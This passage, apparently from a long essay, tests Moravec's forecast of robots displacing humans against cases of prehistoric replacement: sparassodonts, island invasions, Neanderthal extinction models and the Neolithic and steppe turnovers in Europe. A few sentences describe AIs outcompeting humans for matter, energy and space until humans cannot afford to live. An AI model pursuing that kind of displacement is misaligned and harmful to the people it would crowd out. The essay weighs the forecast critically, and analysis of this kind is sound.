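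The timing of the sparassodonts' extinction does not fit the idea that carnivores from the north outcompeted these South American predators. Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)*, used fossils of 66 sparassodont species to estimate how fast new species appeared and old ones died out. Extinctions began to outpace new species about 17 million years ago, some 10 million years before the first northern carnivores arrived. These were procyonids, which ate plants as well as meat and so had different needs from the sparassodonts. The cats, dogs and weasels that would have been closer rivals came only after the last sparassodonts had gone, about 3 million years ago.

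Tarquini and his co-authors also found no sign that sparassodonts did worse when northern carnivores, large flesh-eating birds or carnivorous opossums were more diverse. Sparassodont extinctions rose when some of their likely prey became less diverse, and changes in climate and the uplift of the Andes also seemed to matter. These correlations cannot neatly separate the causes, since cold and drought could have killed predators and prey independently. The argument from timing is stronger, because predators that had not yet arrived could not have competed with sparassodonts.

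More recent work supports the same conclusion but adds little evidence. *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compares the climates in which *Thylacosmilus* lived with those of two species of *Smilodon*, the sabre-toothed cat that came from the north. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), *Thylacosmilus* scored 0.1 with one species and 0.34 with the other. Nobody has found the second species in Argentina, the only place where *Thylacosmilus* is known to have lived, so the higher score gives little reason to infer competition. The main comparison also uses only 28 fossil records for all three animals. Animals that live in the same climate may hunt different prey, so even a high score would have shown only that these animals could have met.

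Moravec was also wrong to treat the southern mammals as mostly marsupials, since most were placentals. The fossil data that Tarquini and colleagues compiled for South America include 477 species of native hoofed mammals and 397 species of sloths, armadillos, anteaters and their relatives, all of them placentals. The data include 264 species of marsupials and their close relatives, including the sparassodonts. These counts cover tens of millions of years, not the moment when the land bridge formed, but they show that South America did not have a large variety of deer-like marsupials. A general superiority of placentals over marsupials cannot explain why so many southern placentals died out.

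### Cats and rats on islands

The best evidence for something like Moravec's claim comes from islands, where newcomers have destroyed native species within a few centuries. *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates* reports that islands make up 5.3 per cent of the world's land but account for 75 per cent of known bird, mammal, amphibian and reptile extinctions since 1500. The most damaging invaders are cats and rats, which people brought with them.

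New Zealand has lost 40 to 50 per cent of its native bird species since humans settled there, and introduced mammalian predators caused more than half of these losses, according to *Responses of New Zealand forest birds to management of introduced mammals*. Worldwide, invasive predators have contributed to 58 per cent of recent bird, mammal and reptile extinctions (87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species), according to figures from Doherty and colleagues quoted in *Open border ecosystems*.

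Rats may not have been the only cause of these losses, since the settlers who brought them also hunted and cleared forests. But conservationists can test the effect of invasive mammals by removing them, which nobody can do for the Pliocene. They have tried this on islands more than 1,200 times, and about 85 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Native species have recovered afterwards. If hunting and forest clearance were the whole explanation, removing the rats would not have helped.

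Most of this damage comes from newcomers eating the natives, not from outcompeting them for food. Rats, for example, can eat all of a ground-nesting bird's eggs, however good the bird is at finding food. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to drive native species extinct. The most vulnerable species live only on islands, have little experience of mammals that hunt or graze, and have nowhere to escape to.

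Competition may take longer to cause extinctions, and most recorded invasions are only a few centuries old, so some competitors may yet win. A defender of Moravec could fairly use this to caution against reading too much into recent extinctions. The same defence does not work for the South American example, because northern immigrants have had millions of years to displace the continent's other mammals. On Carrillo's figures, more than half of its living mammal genera still do not descend from those immigrants.

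Predation may also have mattered in South America, where Carrillo and his co-authors think it could explain the decline of the native hoofed mammals better than competition does. Northern deer, camels and peccaries had evolved alongside placental carnivores. The southern animals had not, and may have been easier to catch. This would help explain why carnivores and even-toed hoofed mammals were the two northern groups that had more genera move south than expected by chance. But Carrillo and his co-authors offer this as a hypothesis, and some of the dates don't fit. Cats and dogs arrived too late to have caused losses early in the Pliocene, and *Toxodon* and *Macrauchenia* belonged to groups that survived alongside such hunters for millions of years after that.

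In South America, nobody has shown that either competition or predation caused most of the extinctions, and changes in climate may have caused more than both. On islands, predation caused most of them, so the island evidence offers only limited support for Moravec's forecast, in which robots compete with humans rather than hunt them. The robots would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. That forecast depends on how far the needs of humans and machines overlap, and on whether humans could keep a share of what both need. Competition and killing also need to be separated in the case of the Neanderthals. Competition models of their extinction assume a contest over food and land, which archaeologists still have to distinguish from killing.

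## Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans settled in Europe. The newcomers were the ancestors of living people, and many writers have described Neanderthals as less intelligent, so the case is an obvious comparison for a post-human successor. Some writers use it to argue against the claim that AIs would trade with humans. But researchers still disagree about why Neanderthals disappeared. Their explanations include hunger, bad luck and interbreeding, and most don't require violence between the two groups.

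### When the two groups met

The best current dates come from DNA. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the genomes of six people from a cave at Ranis in Germany and one from Zlatý kůň in Czechia, who all lived about 45,000 years ago. It estimates that modern humans and Neanderthals overlapped in Europe for at least 5,000 years.

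Neanderthal DNA in the Ranis and Zlatý kůň genomes also helps date when the two groups had children together. A child of a Neanderthal and a modern human inherits whole Neanderthal chromosomes. Chromosomes swap pieces in every later generation, so the stretches of Neanderthal DNA get shorter. The length of the stretches in these genomes suggests that the mixing took place 56 to 98 generations before these people lived, or about 1,600 to 2,800 years at 29 years per generation. The best-preserved man from Ranis lived between 43,400 and 46,580 years ago, so the mixing took place about 45,000 to 49,000 years ago.

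Leonardo Iasi and colleagues reached a similar date in another 2024 study of ancient and modern genomes. Earlier studies often gave older dates. *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating* (2021) cites an estimate of 50,000 to 60,000 years ago, based on the genome of a man who lived at Ust'-Ishim in Siberia. All non-Africans whose DNA has been studied share this episode of mixing, and 2 to 3 per cent of non-Africans' ancestry today is Neanderthal.

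Neanderthals and modern humans shared Europe for 5,000 years, but they may not have lived in the same areas at the same time. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, obtained DNA from 27 Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France. Modern humans had reached northwestern Europe by about 47,000 years ago, but radiocarbon dates for bone tools suggest that the two groups never overlapped in Belgium. In southern Iberia, Neanderthals may have survived until about 36,000 years ago, according to *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* (2020), although other researchers question such late dates.

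Some of the first modern humans in Europe disappeared too. The people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň belonged to a population with only a few hundred breeding members, and Sümer and colleagues found no trace of their ancestry in later people. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure among Neandertals* (2026) reports a much earlier contact, in which Neanderthals received DNA from relatives of early modern humans about 200,000 years ago. The Neanderthals outlasted those early visitors by more than 100,000 years. If a fixed superiority of modern humans caused the final replacement, this long delay still needs to be explained.

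### Competition

Competition models assume that modern humans had an advantage, such as better tools or a broader diet, but it need not be large. By the selection formula, modern humans would need an advantage of about 5 per cent per generation to go from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of Europe's population in 5,000 years, or about 2 per cent to do so in 12,000 years. The 5 per cent advantage is equivalent to roughly two extra deaths a year for every 1,000 Neanderthals.

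The archaeologist Ezra Zubrow made this point in 1989 with a model in which a small difference in mortality was enough to drive the Neanderthals extinct. Later modellers tried to explain where the advantage came from. In 2016 William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki added culture to the Lotka–Volterra equations. In their model, a small group of modern humans with a more developed culture could displace a larger Neanderthal population, even if both were equally good at learning. In 2020 Axel Timmermann simulated both groups on a map of Ice Age climate and vegetation. He got a realistic extinction only when he made modern humans much better at exploiting scarce food.

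Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, call it unsurprising that Neanderthals die out in models that assume modern humans were superior. These models show that an advantage would have been enough to cause the extinction, but evidence that modern humans had one has to come from elsewhere.

The evidence that modern humans could get more out of the same land than Neanderthals is mixed. Art, complex tools and denser populations became much more common in Europe around the time of the replacement and in the ten thousand years after it, as we would expect if modern humans had this advantage. But in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration and random species drift*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) point out that the two groups' tools were indistinguishable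 in the Levant shortly before the replacement. They suggest that the cultural changes in Europe may have been a result of the expansion and the contact between the two groups, rather than the reason modern humans replaced Neanderthals.

Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, looked for signs of competition by comparing where Neanderthals and modern humans lived with where they could have lived. They used dated archaeological sites and climate simulations for three climatic phases between 43,300 and 36,500 years ago. An algorithm identified the climate and terrain each group had lived in, then mapped all the other places with similar conditions. In the last phase, which was mild, Neanderthals could have spread over a wider area without changing their way of life, but their range shrank to the Mediterranean while modern humans expanded across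 central and southern Europe. The researchers concluded that competition, rather than climate, had confined the Neanderthals.

The argument depends on only five Neanderthal sites from the last phase. The map based on the previous phase correctly predicted three or four of them, depending on how strict the test was, but it covered so much of Europe that chance could explain the success. None of the three results was statistically significant. Most researchers also now think that Neanderthals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago, before the last phase began. Banks and colleagues had to identify each group by its stone tools, but archaeologists still disagree about who made some of the tools.

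The main question is whether Neanderthals lost ground to people who hunted the same deer or to people who attacked them. Even perfect maps of where each group lived over time could not settle it, because the maps would look the same in either case.

### Chance, with a steady supply of newcomers

Kolodny and Feldman asked whether modern humans needed any advantage to replace Neanderthals. In their model, Europe and Africa each contain a fixed number of hunter-gatherer bands. At each step, a randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another band from the same region replaces it. Occasionally a band from Africa arrives in Europe and may fill the gap instead. Neanderthal and modern bands are equally likely to die out and equally likely to spread, so changes in their shares within Europe are due to drift.

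Modern humans are still certain to replace the Neanderthals eventually, however rarely they arrive, as long as people migrate only from Africa to Europe. Suppose that Europe has room for 100 bands and one modern band gets established. Its descendants have a 1 per cent chance of eventually filling the continent, the same as any other band's, so most arriving bands leave no lasting descendants. But more keep arriving. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 per cent after 100 arrivals and 99 per cent after about 460. Neanderthals have no reserve population elsewhere, so they can't return once they die out in Europe.

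To test whether drift would take too long, Kolodny and Feldman ran 500 simulations for each size of European population and compared the results with an overlap of 12,000 years between Neanderthals and modern humans. If Europe held 5,000 people in bands of 50, drift would be fast enough as long as each territory changed hands at least about once every 500 years. If the overlap lasted only 5,000 years, each territory would have to change hands about every 200 years. Nobody knows how often Ice Age bands died out, but neither rate is obviously too high.

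Archaeologists have no good evidence that Neanderthals moved into Africa. When Kolodny and Feldman allowed such migration in their model, the larger population was still more likely to replace the smaller one. With ten times as many bands in Africa as in Europe, and equal numbers of migrants in each direction, Neanderthals took over both continents only about one time in ten. Drift could also have overwhelmed a small Neanderthal advantage.

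Vaesen and colleagues object that the model assumes both groups competed for the same habitats. It also treats them as unable to interbreed, which we know is false. In its favour, the model's prediction differs from that of strong selection. Under drift, modern humans could sometimes grow to a large share of Europe's population and then fall back, which would be very unlikely if they had a strong advantage. The lost population of Ranis and Zlatý kůň loosely fits this pattern, but it was probably too small to be a good test.

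Kolodny and Feldman's model, in which neither Neanderthals nor modern humans have an advantage, is compatible with violent as well as peaceful replacement. Bands in the model die out for unspecified reasons, which could include starvation, illness or losing a fight. The equations would describe the result just as well if the two groups had raided each other constantly and each had won half the time.

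### Small numbers

Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations without modern humans, using software that conservation biologists use for endangered animals. They gave the Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers and tried starting populations of 50 to 5,000 people, with ten runs of 10,000 years for each setting.

Inbreeding alone was rarely enough. With levels of harmful genes like those of modern humans, only populations that started with 50 people were at risk. *Allee effects* mattered much more. These occur when a population is so thinly spread that its members have trouble finding mates, or helpers for hunting and childcare. Vaesen and colleagues modelled only the effect on births:

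share of women giving birth each year = 0.33 × N/(N + A)

N is the size of the population and A is the strength of the effect. If A is zero, a third of women give birth each year, so each has a child every three years. With 1,000 people and A = 301, the share falls to about a quarter, or a child every four years, and the population dies out in all ten runs. Among recent hunter-gatherer peoples, the average gap between births ranges from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so four years is ordinary.

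But nobody has measured A for Neanderthals or for modern humans. The model also doesn't easily explain why Neanderthals disappeared around the time modern humans arrived. Genetic studies suggest that Neanderthal numbers had been low for about 400,000 years. If the risk of extinction had been constant throughout, the chance of it happening in any particular 10,000-year period, such as the one when modern humans arrived, would be only about 1 in 40. Vaesen and colleagues reply that modern humans may have contributed by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another. In that case, modern humans helped cause the extinction without fighting the Neanderthals or taking their food.

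Recent DNA evidence counts against another version of this explanation, in which the Neanderthals slowly deteriorated through inbreeding. Neanderthals in the Altai Mountains of Siberia had closely related parents, but Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no sign of such parentage in a well-preserved genome from Goyet, in Belgium, from about 45,000 years ago. Late Neanderthals were also not significantly worse off than early ones on three measures of harmful mutations. The evidence doesn't suggest that the population was already collapsing, though a modest decline could have escaped notice because there are few good Neanderthal genomes to compare.

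Fewer births could have ended the Neanderthals even if there were as many as 70,000 of them. In *Living on the edge*, Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019) modelled a population of that size, including 35,000 women and girls, across three regions of Europe. They lowered the fertility of women aged 18 to 20 and counted the Neanderthals as extinct once the number of women and girls fell below 5,000.

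| Fall in young women's fertility | Chance of extinction | Average time to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | – |
| 2.7% | 53% | about 11,200 years |
| 5% | 75% | about 7,100 years |
| 8% | 93% | about 4,800 years |

Poor nutrition could have caused a fall in fertility of this size, because women with little body fat are less fertile. Food could have become scarce because the climate worsened or because modern humans competed for it. Modern humans would have contributed to the extinction only if they competed for food, in which case they did so by causing deprivation. The model cannot distinguish between climate and competition. It also doesn't establish that fertility fell, since the researchers lowered it until the simulated extinction matched the known date.

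### Absorption

Neanderthals might also have disappeared into the families of the newcomers. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance*, imagine small groups of modern humans joining Neanderthal communities again and again. In each round, newcomers replace a fraction χ of the community and then have children with the rest. After j rounds, the Neanderthal share of the community's genes is:

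q = (1 − χ)^j

If newcomers make up one fifteenth of the community in each round, the Neanderthal share falls to a half after 10 rounds and to about 0.5 per cent after 77. At one round every 150 years, 77 rounds would take about 11,500 years. Amadei and colleagues find that rounds of 0.8 to 8 per cent would make the replacement almost complete in 10,000 to 30,000 years. This process doesn't require either group to have an advantage or anyone to die early.

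If that were so, late Neanderthals should have had a lot of modern human ancestry. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues looked for it and found no stretch of modern human DNA longer than 0.41 centimorgans (a unit of distance along a chromosome). A Neanderthal with a modern human ancestor in the previous 500 generations should have several stretches longer than one centimorgan. Researchers now have nuclear DNA (the DNA in the cell's chromosomes) from 16 Neanderthals who lived within the last 50,000 years, and none shows recent modern human ancestry.

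Amadei and colleagues, writing before the new genomes appeared, accepted that the low modern human ancestry of late Neanderthals seemed to conflict with their model. They replied that mixing was uneven, and that anyone from that time whom we still recognize as a Neanderthal must have come from an isolated community that mixing had not reached. This is possible, since people with mostly modern DNA would be classified as modern humans. But a population partway through such a change should also include people with roughly equal amounts of both ancestries, and researchers have not yet found any.

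By contrast, all 13 early modern humans from Europe and Asia who lived more than 40,000 years ago and whose genomes researchers have sequenced had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only 4 to 10 generations back. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for this imbalance, including that the children of mixed couples usually grew up among modern humans. If so, Neanderthal communities lost some of their children to modern human ones, and their remaining members were still fully Neanderthal. This is absorption in the opposite direction from the dilution model, in which modern humans gradually turned Neanderthal communities into their own kind.

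Some Neanderthals were absorbed into modern human populations, but absorption probably doesn't account for most of the last Neanderthals. Most of the Neanderthal DNA in people today comes from one episode of interbreeding, which happened thousands of years before the last Neanderthals died and probably outside northwestern Europe. Known Europeans with more recent Neanderthal ancestors, such as a man who lived about 40,000 years ago at Peștera cu Oase in Romania, contributed little or nothing to later populations. The proportion of Neanderthal ancestry in living people, 2 to 3 per cent, is less informative because even complete absorption could have produced it. If 5,000 Neanderthals had merged completely into a population of 200,000 modern humans, their share would have been about 2.4 per cent.

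### Why incompatible models all succeed

These explanations can't all be the main cause, yet each model produces an extinction. One reason is that the modellers already knew the Neanderthals had died out, so they could adjust uncertain values, such as the strength of an Allee effect or the number of immigrants, until the simulated Neanderthals disappeared in a realistic time.

Another reason is that a small excess of deaths over births would have been enough. For a population to shrink to a seventh of its size in 10,000 years, as in Degioanni and colleagues' definition of extinction, deaths have to exceed births by an average of only about 2 a year for every 10,000 people, or about 4 for the same decline in 5,000 years. Almost anything that makes life slightly harder could have this effect, and several small causes could easily have added up.

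Probability theory makes it clear how little the outcome can tell us. When we compare two explanations, new evidence changes their relative odds by this ratio:

probability of the evidence if the first is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the second is true

If one model gives Neanderthals a 95 per cent chance of disappearing and another gives them a 100 per cent chance, their disappearance favours the second by a factor of only 1.05. To choose between models, we need evidence on which they disagree. DNA provides some evidence against the dilution model, which predicted that late Neanderthals would have recent modern human ancestry. None of the 16 tested did. If half of all late Neanderthals had such ancestry, the chance of that result would be about 1 in 65,000. This figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence, since many of the 16 come from the same small region and may not be typical,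 but the DNA is still far more informative than the extinction.

Researchers have already made one such mistake about the Neanderthals. Until 2010 they had only Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA, a small part of the genome that people inherit from their mothers, and living people have no Neanderthal version of it. *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion into Europe* (2004) fitted a detailed simulation to this fact and concluded that the two groups had hardly interbred, most likely because they couldn't have children together or because the children did badly. But Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA could also have entered the modern human population and then vanished through genetic drift, as *A question of scale* (2010) explains. When geneticists read the rest of the Neanderthal genome, they found clear evidence of interbreeding, which showed that the simulation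 had reproduced the known facts from a false premise.

### Wounds and butchered bones

If modern humans had killed most of the Neanderthals, we might find evidence of it in Neanderthal bones. Researchers have argued about two skeletons in particular. One is Shanidar 3, a male from a cave in Iraqi Kurdistan. Something sharp cut into one of his ribs, and the bone had begun to heal before he died. Experiments on animal carcasses suggest that a light thrown spear could have made the wound. Some archaeologists think only modern humans had such weapons, so a modern human may have attacked him. But another Neanderthal or an accident could also have been responsible.

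The other skeleton, from Saint-Césaire in France, has a healed skull fracture that looks like the result of a blow from a sharp tool. The attacker was probably standing close by and could have belonged to either group. The victim survived, perhaps with help from companions.

A 2018 comparison of skulls by Judith Beier and colleagues found similar rates of head injury in Neanderthals and in the modern humans who came after them. This counts against the common idea that Neanderthals were unusually violent. The comparison doesn't show who caused the injuries, and an attack that damages only soft tissue leaves no mark on a skull.

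In the cave of Goyet, people butchered several Neanderthals and apparently ate them. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that the individuals whose DNA they could read were women or teenage girls and two young males, one of them a newborn. None were close relatives, and chemical traces in the bones suggest that they had not grown up in the area. This seems to fit a group that captured or killed outsiders better than a family that ate its own dead during a famine, although the cut marks don't show how the individuals died.

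The killers were more likely other Neanderthals than modern humans. If modern humans reached Belgium only after the Neanderthals had gone, as the dates of the bone tools suggest, only other Neanderthals could have done it. But modern humans were living at Ranis, in Germany, at roughly the same time, and radiocarbon dates this old are not precise enough to rule out a visit to Belgium. If the killers were Neanderthals, Goyet is evidence of violence between Neanderthal groups and does little to explain why they all disappeared.

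According to *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP and Neanderthal territorial habitability* (2025), nobody has substantiated proposals of direct confrontation between Neanderthals and modern humans. Degioanni and colleagues argue that Neanderthals lived too far apart for violence to explain more than local losses. When they simulated a war by cutting adult survival by 10 per cent, the whole population died out almost at once, far too fast to fit the archaeological record.

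That is good evidence against a continent-wide war of extermination, but it doesn't rule out killing on a smaller scale. If births had otherwise matched deaths, and survivors had not had more children to make up for the losses, killing 4 in every 10,000 people each year would have reduced the population to a seventh of its original size in 5,000 years. For a population of 70,000, that is 28 killings a year at first, spread across Europe.

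If 40 in every 1,000 Neanderthals died each year from all causes, the extra killings would account for about 1 per cent of deaths, and 99 of every 100 skeletons would belong to people who had died of something else. Because so few skeletons are known from this period, we should expect to find no clear victim of modern humans even if such killings were the deciding cause, just as we would if there had been none.

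### What specialists think

In 2021 Krist Vaesen and two colleagues published a survey of 216 palaeoanthropologists. Most thought the Neanderthals disappeared mainly because their population was small and scattered, but respondents were deeply divided about the roles of climate and of competition with modern humans. The majority view doesn't rule out other causes, since a small population is more vulnerable to almost any other threat, including hunger, disease and raids.

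The Neanderthals' disappearance only partly supports the conflict argument. Modern humans did replace them, over thousands of years across Europe, but nobody has shown that fighting was the main cause. The case also gives the gradualist argument some support, because modern humans absorbed some Neanderthals and ordinary variation in births could have eliminated the rest. But occasional killing, or hunger caused by the newcomers, could also have produced a slow decline that left few wounded skeletons. The outcome doesn't show that modern humans were more intelligent either, since some models reproduce it with two equally able groups.

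## Migration and mixing in prehistoric Europe

After the Neanderthals disappeared, newcomers replaced most of the population in large parts of Europe at least twice more. From about 6500 BC, farmers with ancestors in Anatolia (modern Turkey) spread among the hunter-gatherers. From about 3000 BC, people with ancestors on the steppe, the grasslands north of the Black and Caspian Seas, spread among the farmers. Geneticists have read the DNA of thousands of prehistoric people, so they know far more about who replaced whom in these cases than in the Neanderthals' case. They know much less about why these replacements happened. Most of the clear evidence of mass killing seems to be of farmers killing other farmers.

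### How ancient DNA measures turnover

Ancestry turnover is the share of a region's genetic ancestry that comes from newcomers after a given date. To measure it, geneticists look for gene variants that were common in one group and rare in the other. Suppose a variant had a frequency of 80 per cent among the farmers and 20 per cent among the hunter-gatherers. If its frequency in a later village is 65 per cent, and x is the share of the village's ancestry that comes from farmers, then:

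0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.65

This gives x = 0.75. A single variant is weak evidence because drift also changes its frequency, so researchers combine hundreds of thousands of variants.

A 75 per cent turnover in ancestry could have happened in many different ways. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, point out that DNA does not directly record behaviour or how a population expanded. The earlier residents may have died violently, gone hungry, moved away, had fewer children, or even kept up their numbers. LaPolice and colleagues assume, from earlier estimates, that farming could support twenty times as many people on the same land as hunting and gathering. If 100 hunter-gatherers stayed in a valley and 2,000 farmers joined them, the farmers would supply about 95 per cent of the valley's ancestry even if no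 one had died early.

### Farmers reach Denmark

Denmark has one of the most detailed records of both turnovers. In *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (2024), Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues studied 100 skeletons that span 7,300 years. For more than 4,000 years the hunter-gatherers hardly changed genetically, although their tools did. When farmers arrived about 5,900 years ago, ancestry, diet and vegetation changed abruptly.

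The first Danish farmers had 10 to 35 per cent hunter-gatherer ancestry, but most of it came from hunter-gatherers elsewhere, with whom the farmers' ancestors had mixed before reaching Denmark. Only some individuals had ancestry from Danish hunter-gatherers. It made up less than about 10 per cent of their ancestry, and most of them lived at least 500 years after the farmers arrived. A geneticist who compared only "farmer" and "hunter-gatherer" ancestry would greatly overestimate how many residents the newcomers absorbed.

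At least one resident did join them. A man from Dragsholm had hunter-gatherer ancestry, but he ate a farmer's diet, and his companions buried him with farmers' goods. Others may have lived on for a while in isolated groups. About the rest, Allentoft and colleagues are frank: "We do not know how the Mesolithic Ertebølle population disappeared." (These were the last hunter-gatherers of Denmark.)

### The wave of advance

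Higher birth rates could explain much of the farmers' spread. In the early 1970s the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza compared the radiocarbon dates of the earliest farming sites with their distance from the Near East. They found that farming had advanced at about 1 km a year. A later estimate is 0.6 to 1.3 km a year.

They explained the speed with a model in which farmers multiply where they live and their children settle a short distance away, in no particular direction. If n is the number of farmers per square kilometre at position x and time t, then:

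∂n/∂t = r n(1 − n/K) + D ∂²n/∂x²

Here r is the growth rate when there is plenty of room, K is the density at which the land is full, and D measures how far people move. At the leading edge farmers are scarce, so n/K is close to zero and the first term is simply rn. Suppose the density there falls off as e^(−k(x − vt)), where v is the speed of the front and k is the steepness of the fall. Substituting this into the equation gives kv = r + Dk², or v = r/k + Dk. A population that starts in one limited area spreads at the lowest speed this allows, which occurs when k = √(r/D):

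v = 2√(rD)

If the population grows by 2 per cent a year (r = 0.02) and D is 12 square kilometres a year, v = 2√0.24, or about 0.98 km a year. With this D, people typically move about 5 km east or west, and as far north or south, in a year. LaPolice and colleagues found that steps of 5 km also gave the best match to the observed speed in their simulations. But nobody has measured how far prehistoric farmers moved, and other combinations of r and D would give the same speed.

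At 1 km a year, farming would take 3,000 years to cross 3,000 km, but any one valley could change much faster. Ahead of the front, the number of farmers in a given place rises by about 4 per cent a year, half from births and half from new arrivals. Farmers could go from 1 per cent of the number the land could support to half of it in a little over a century. A hunter-gatherer's grandchildren could therefore have become a small minority in their own valley.

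The farming population probably grew through more births rather than better health, since researchers associate the shift to farming with poorer nutrition and more disease. Fibiger, Ahlström and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe*, note that mobile groups have to carry their small children, which limits family size, while farmers could store wealth in cleared land and livestock and support larger families. Whether this growth harmed hunter-gatherers depends on what the farmers took from them. Pollen from a Danish lake shows that farmers soon cleared some of the original forest, which would have reduced the hunter-gatherers' hunting grounds, although by then their protein came mostly from the sea.

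The formula for the front's speed does not include the hunter-gatherers. If the farmers' population growth and movement stayed the same, the front would advance at 1 km a year whether the land was empty, its residents moved aside, or the farmers killed everyone they met.

### Learning and intermarriage

Farming could also have spread because hunter-gatherers learned it from their neighbours. LaPolice and colleagues simulated people who aged, moved, competed for resources and passed on marked stretches of DNA. Each year, hunter-gatherers with farmers nearby had some chance of taking up farming. The researchers then compared the ancestry at the end of the simulation with that of 618 people who lived in Europe during the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, taking into account how far each had lived from Anatolia.

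In the model that matched best, one in 1,000 farmers at the front converted one hunter-gatherer to farming each year. Such learning accounted for only about 0.5 per cent of the speed at which the front advanced, whereas earlier work based on speed alone had allowed for as much as 40 per cent. If no hunter-gatherers learned to farm and all the mixing came from couples with one partner from each group, those couples could have accounted for less than 3 per cent of matings.

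Such small rates matter because the mixing happens before the population grows. Suppose ten farming families settle an empty corner of a valley and one hunter-gatherer family joins them. The eleven families multiply until the valley is full, and the hunter-gatherers' descendants still make up about one eleventh of its population. If hunter-gatherers join at the same rate each time the farmers move on, the Anatolian share of ancestry after ten valleys is (10/11)^10, or about 39 per cent. Real European farmers had more than 75 per cent Anatolian ancestry, so very few hunter-gatherers can have joined them at the front.

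Low ancestry turnover is also poor evidence against migration. In some of the simulations, farming spread mostly through the movement of farmers, yet the original farmers' ancestry hardly got beyond the region where they started. The people who carried farming to the far end of the map were mostly descendants of hunter-gatherers who had joined the farmers along the way.

The model cannot show whether farmers killed hunter-gatherers, because it does not simulate fighting. The simulated people die only of age or of local competition for resources. LaPolice and colleagues also warn that what they call learning could include coercion, for example if hunter-gatherers took up farming because armed neighbours had left them no other way to live.

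In many places, farmers and hunter-gatherers lived near each other for a long time. At the Iron Gates, a gorge on the Danube, they were neighbours for centuries with very little mixing. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* cites evidence that hunter-gatherers in Portugal persisted for at least 500 years after farming began there. Some late farming-era people in Germany had up to 85 per cent hunter-gatherer ancestry. This evidence counts against the idea that farmers exterminated hunter-gatherers wherever they met them, but it is compatible with occasional raids and with farmers taking the best land first and the rest later.

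### Where the residents held on

Population turnover was not inevitable. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* found that the population around the lower Dnipro, in Ukraine, stayed genetically much the same for 4,000 years, throughout the period when newcomers replaced hunter-gatherers elsewhere.

The wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse had a more mixed history. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, analysed 112 people from the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. The arrival of farmers changed 70 to 100 per cent of ancestry in most of Europe, but people in these wetlands kept about 50 per cent hunter-gatherer ancestry until about 2500 BC, some 3,000 years longer than in most regions. They made pottery and grew some crops but went on hunting, fishing and gathering in a landscape that suited those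 activities better than it suited early farming.

The competition equations predict this. Farmers wanted dry, fertile soil, and the wetland people lived largely on food from rivers and marshes, so neither group took much of what the other needed. The newcomers' ancestry still reached the wetlands, mainly through women from farming communities who had children with local men. These women may have brought knowledge of farming.

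### Steppe ancestry

The second turnover began when herders related to the Yamnaya, a steppe people, moved west and mixed with farmers. In 2015, teams led by Wolfgang Haak and by Morten Allentoft showed that steppe ancestry had spread through much of Europe in this period. People of two archaeological cultures named for their pottery, Corded Ware and later Bell Beaker, carried it.

Allentoft and colleagues found that the farmers' Anatolian ancestry had been dominant in Denmark for less than 50 generations when the steppe newcomers arrived. The first person with steppe ancestry lived 876 to 1,100 years after the first with Anatolian ancestry. Later Danes had about 60 to 85 per cent steppe ancestry and only 3 to 18 per cent from Scandinavian farmers. The last known people with farmer ancestry and no steppe ancestry lived about 4,600 years ago, a couple of centuries after Corded Ware customs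 first appeared in Denmark.

Higher birth rates are a less convincing explanation this time, because the people whom the newcomers replaced already grew crops and kept animals, and the chemical traces of diet in Danish bones hardly changed. The newcomers may still have had larger families, but not because only they farmed.

Britain's turnover was greater still. *The return of the Beaker Folk?* summarizes the main evidence, a 2018 study led by Iñigo Olalde of 400 people from Neolithic and Bronze Age Europe, 226 of whom were buried with Bell Beaker objects. Olalde and colleagues' 2026 paper traces the newcomers largely to the lower Rhine and Meuse, where Corded Ware migrants had mixed with the wetland people, and estimates that they replaced 90 to 100 per cent of Britain's earlier ancestry. *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers* adds 30 people from south-western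 England. The newcomers there had about 20 per cent farmer ancestry, but the migrants already had farmers among their ancestors on the Continent, so this figure does not show how much of the British farmers' ancestry survived.

Pottery styles and ancestry did not always spread together. In the western Netherlands, people with little or no steppe ancestry used Corded Ware pottery. In Iberia, people buried with Bell Beaker objects descended mostly from local farmers. An archaeologist who judged only by the objects would have counted both as replacements.

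### Male lines and female lines

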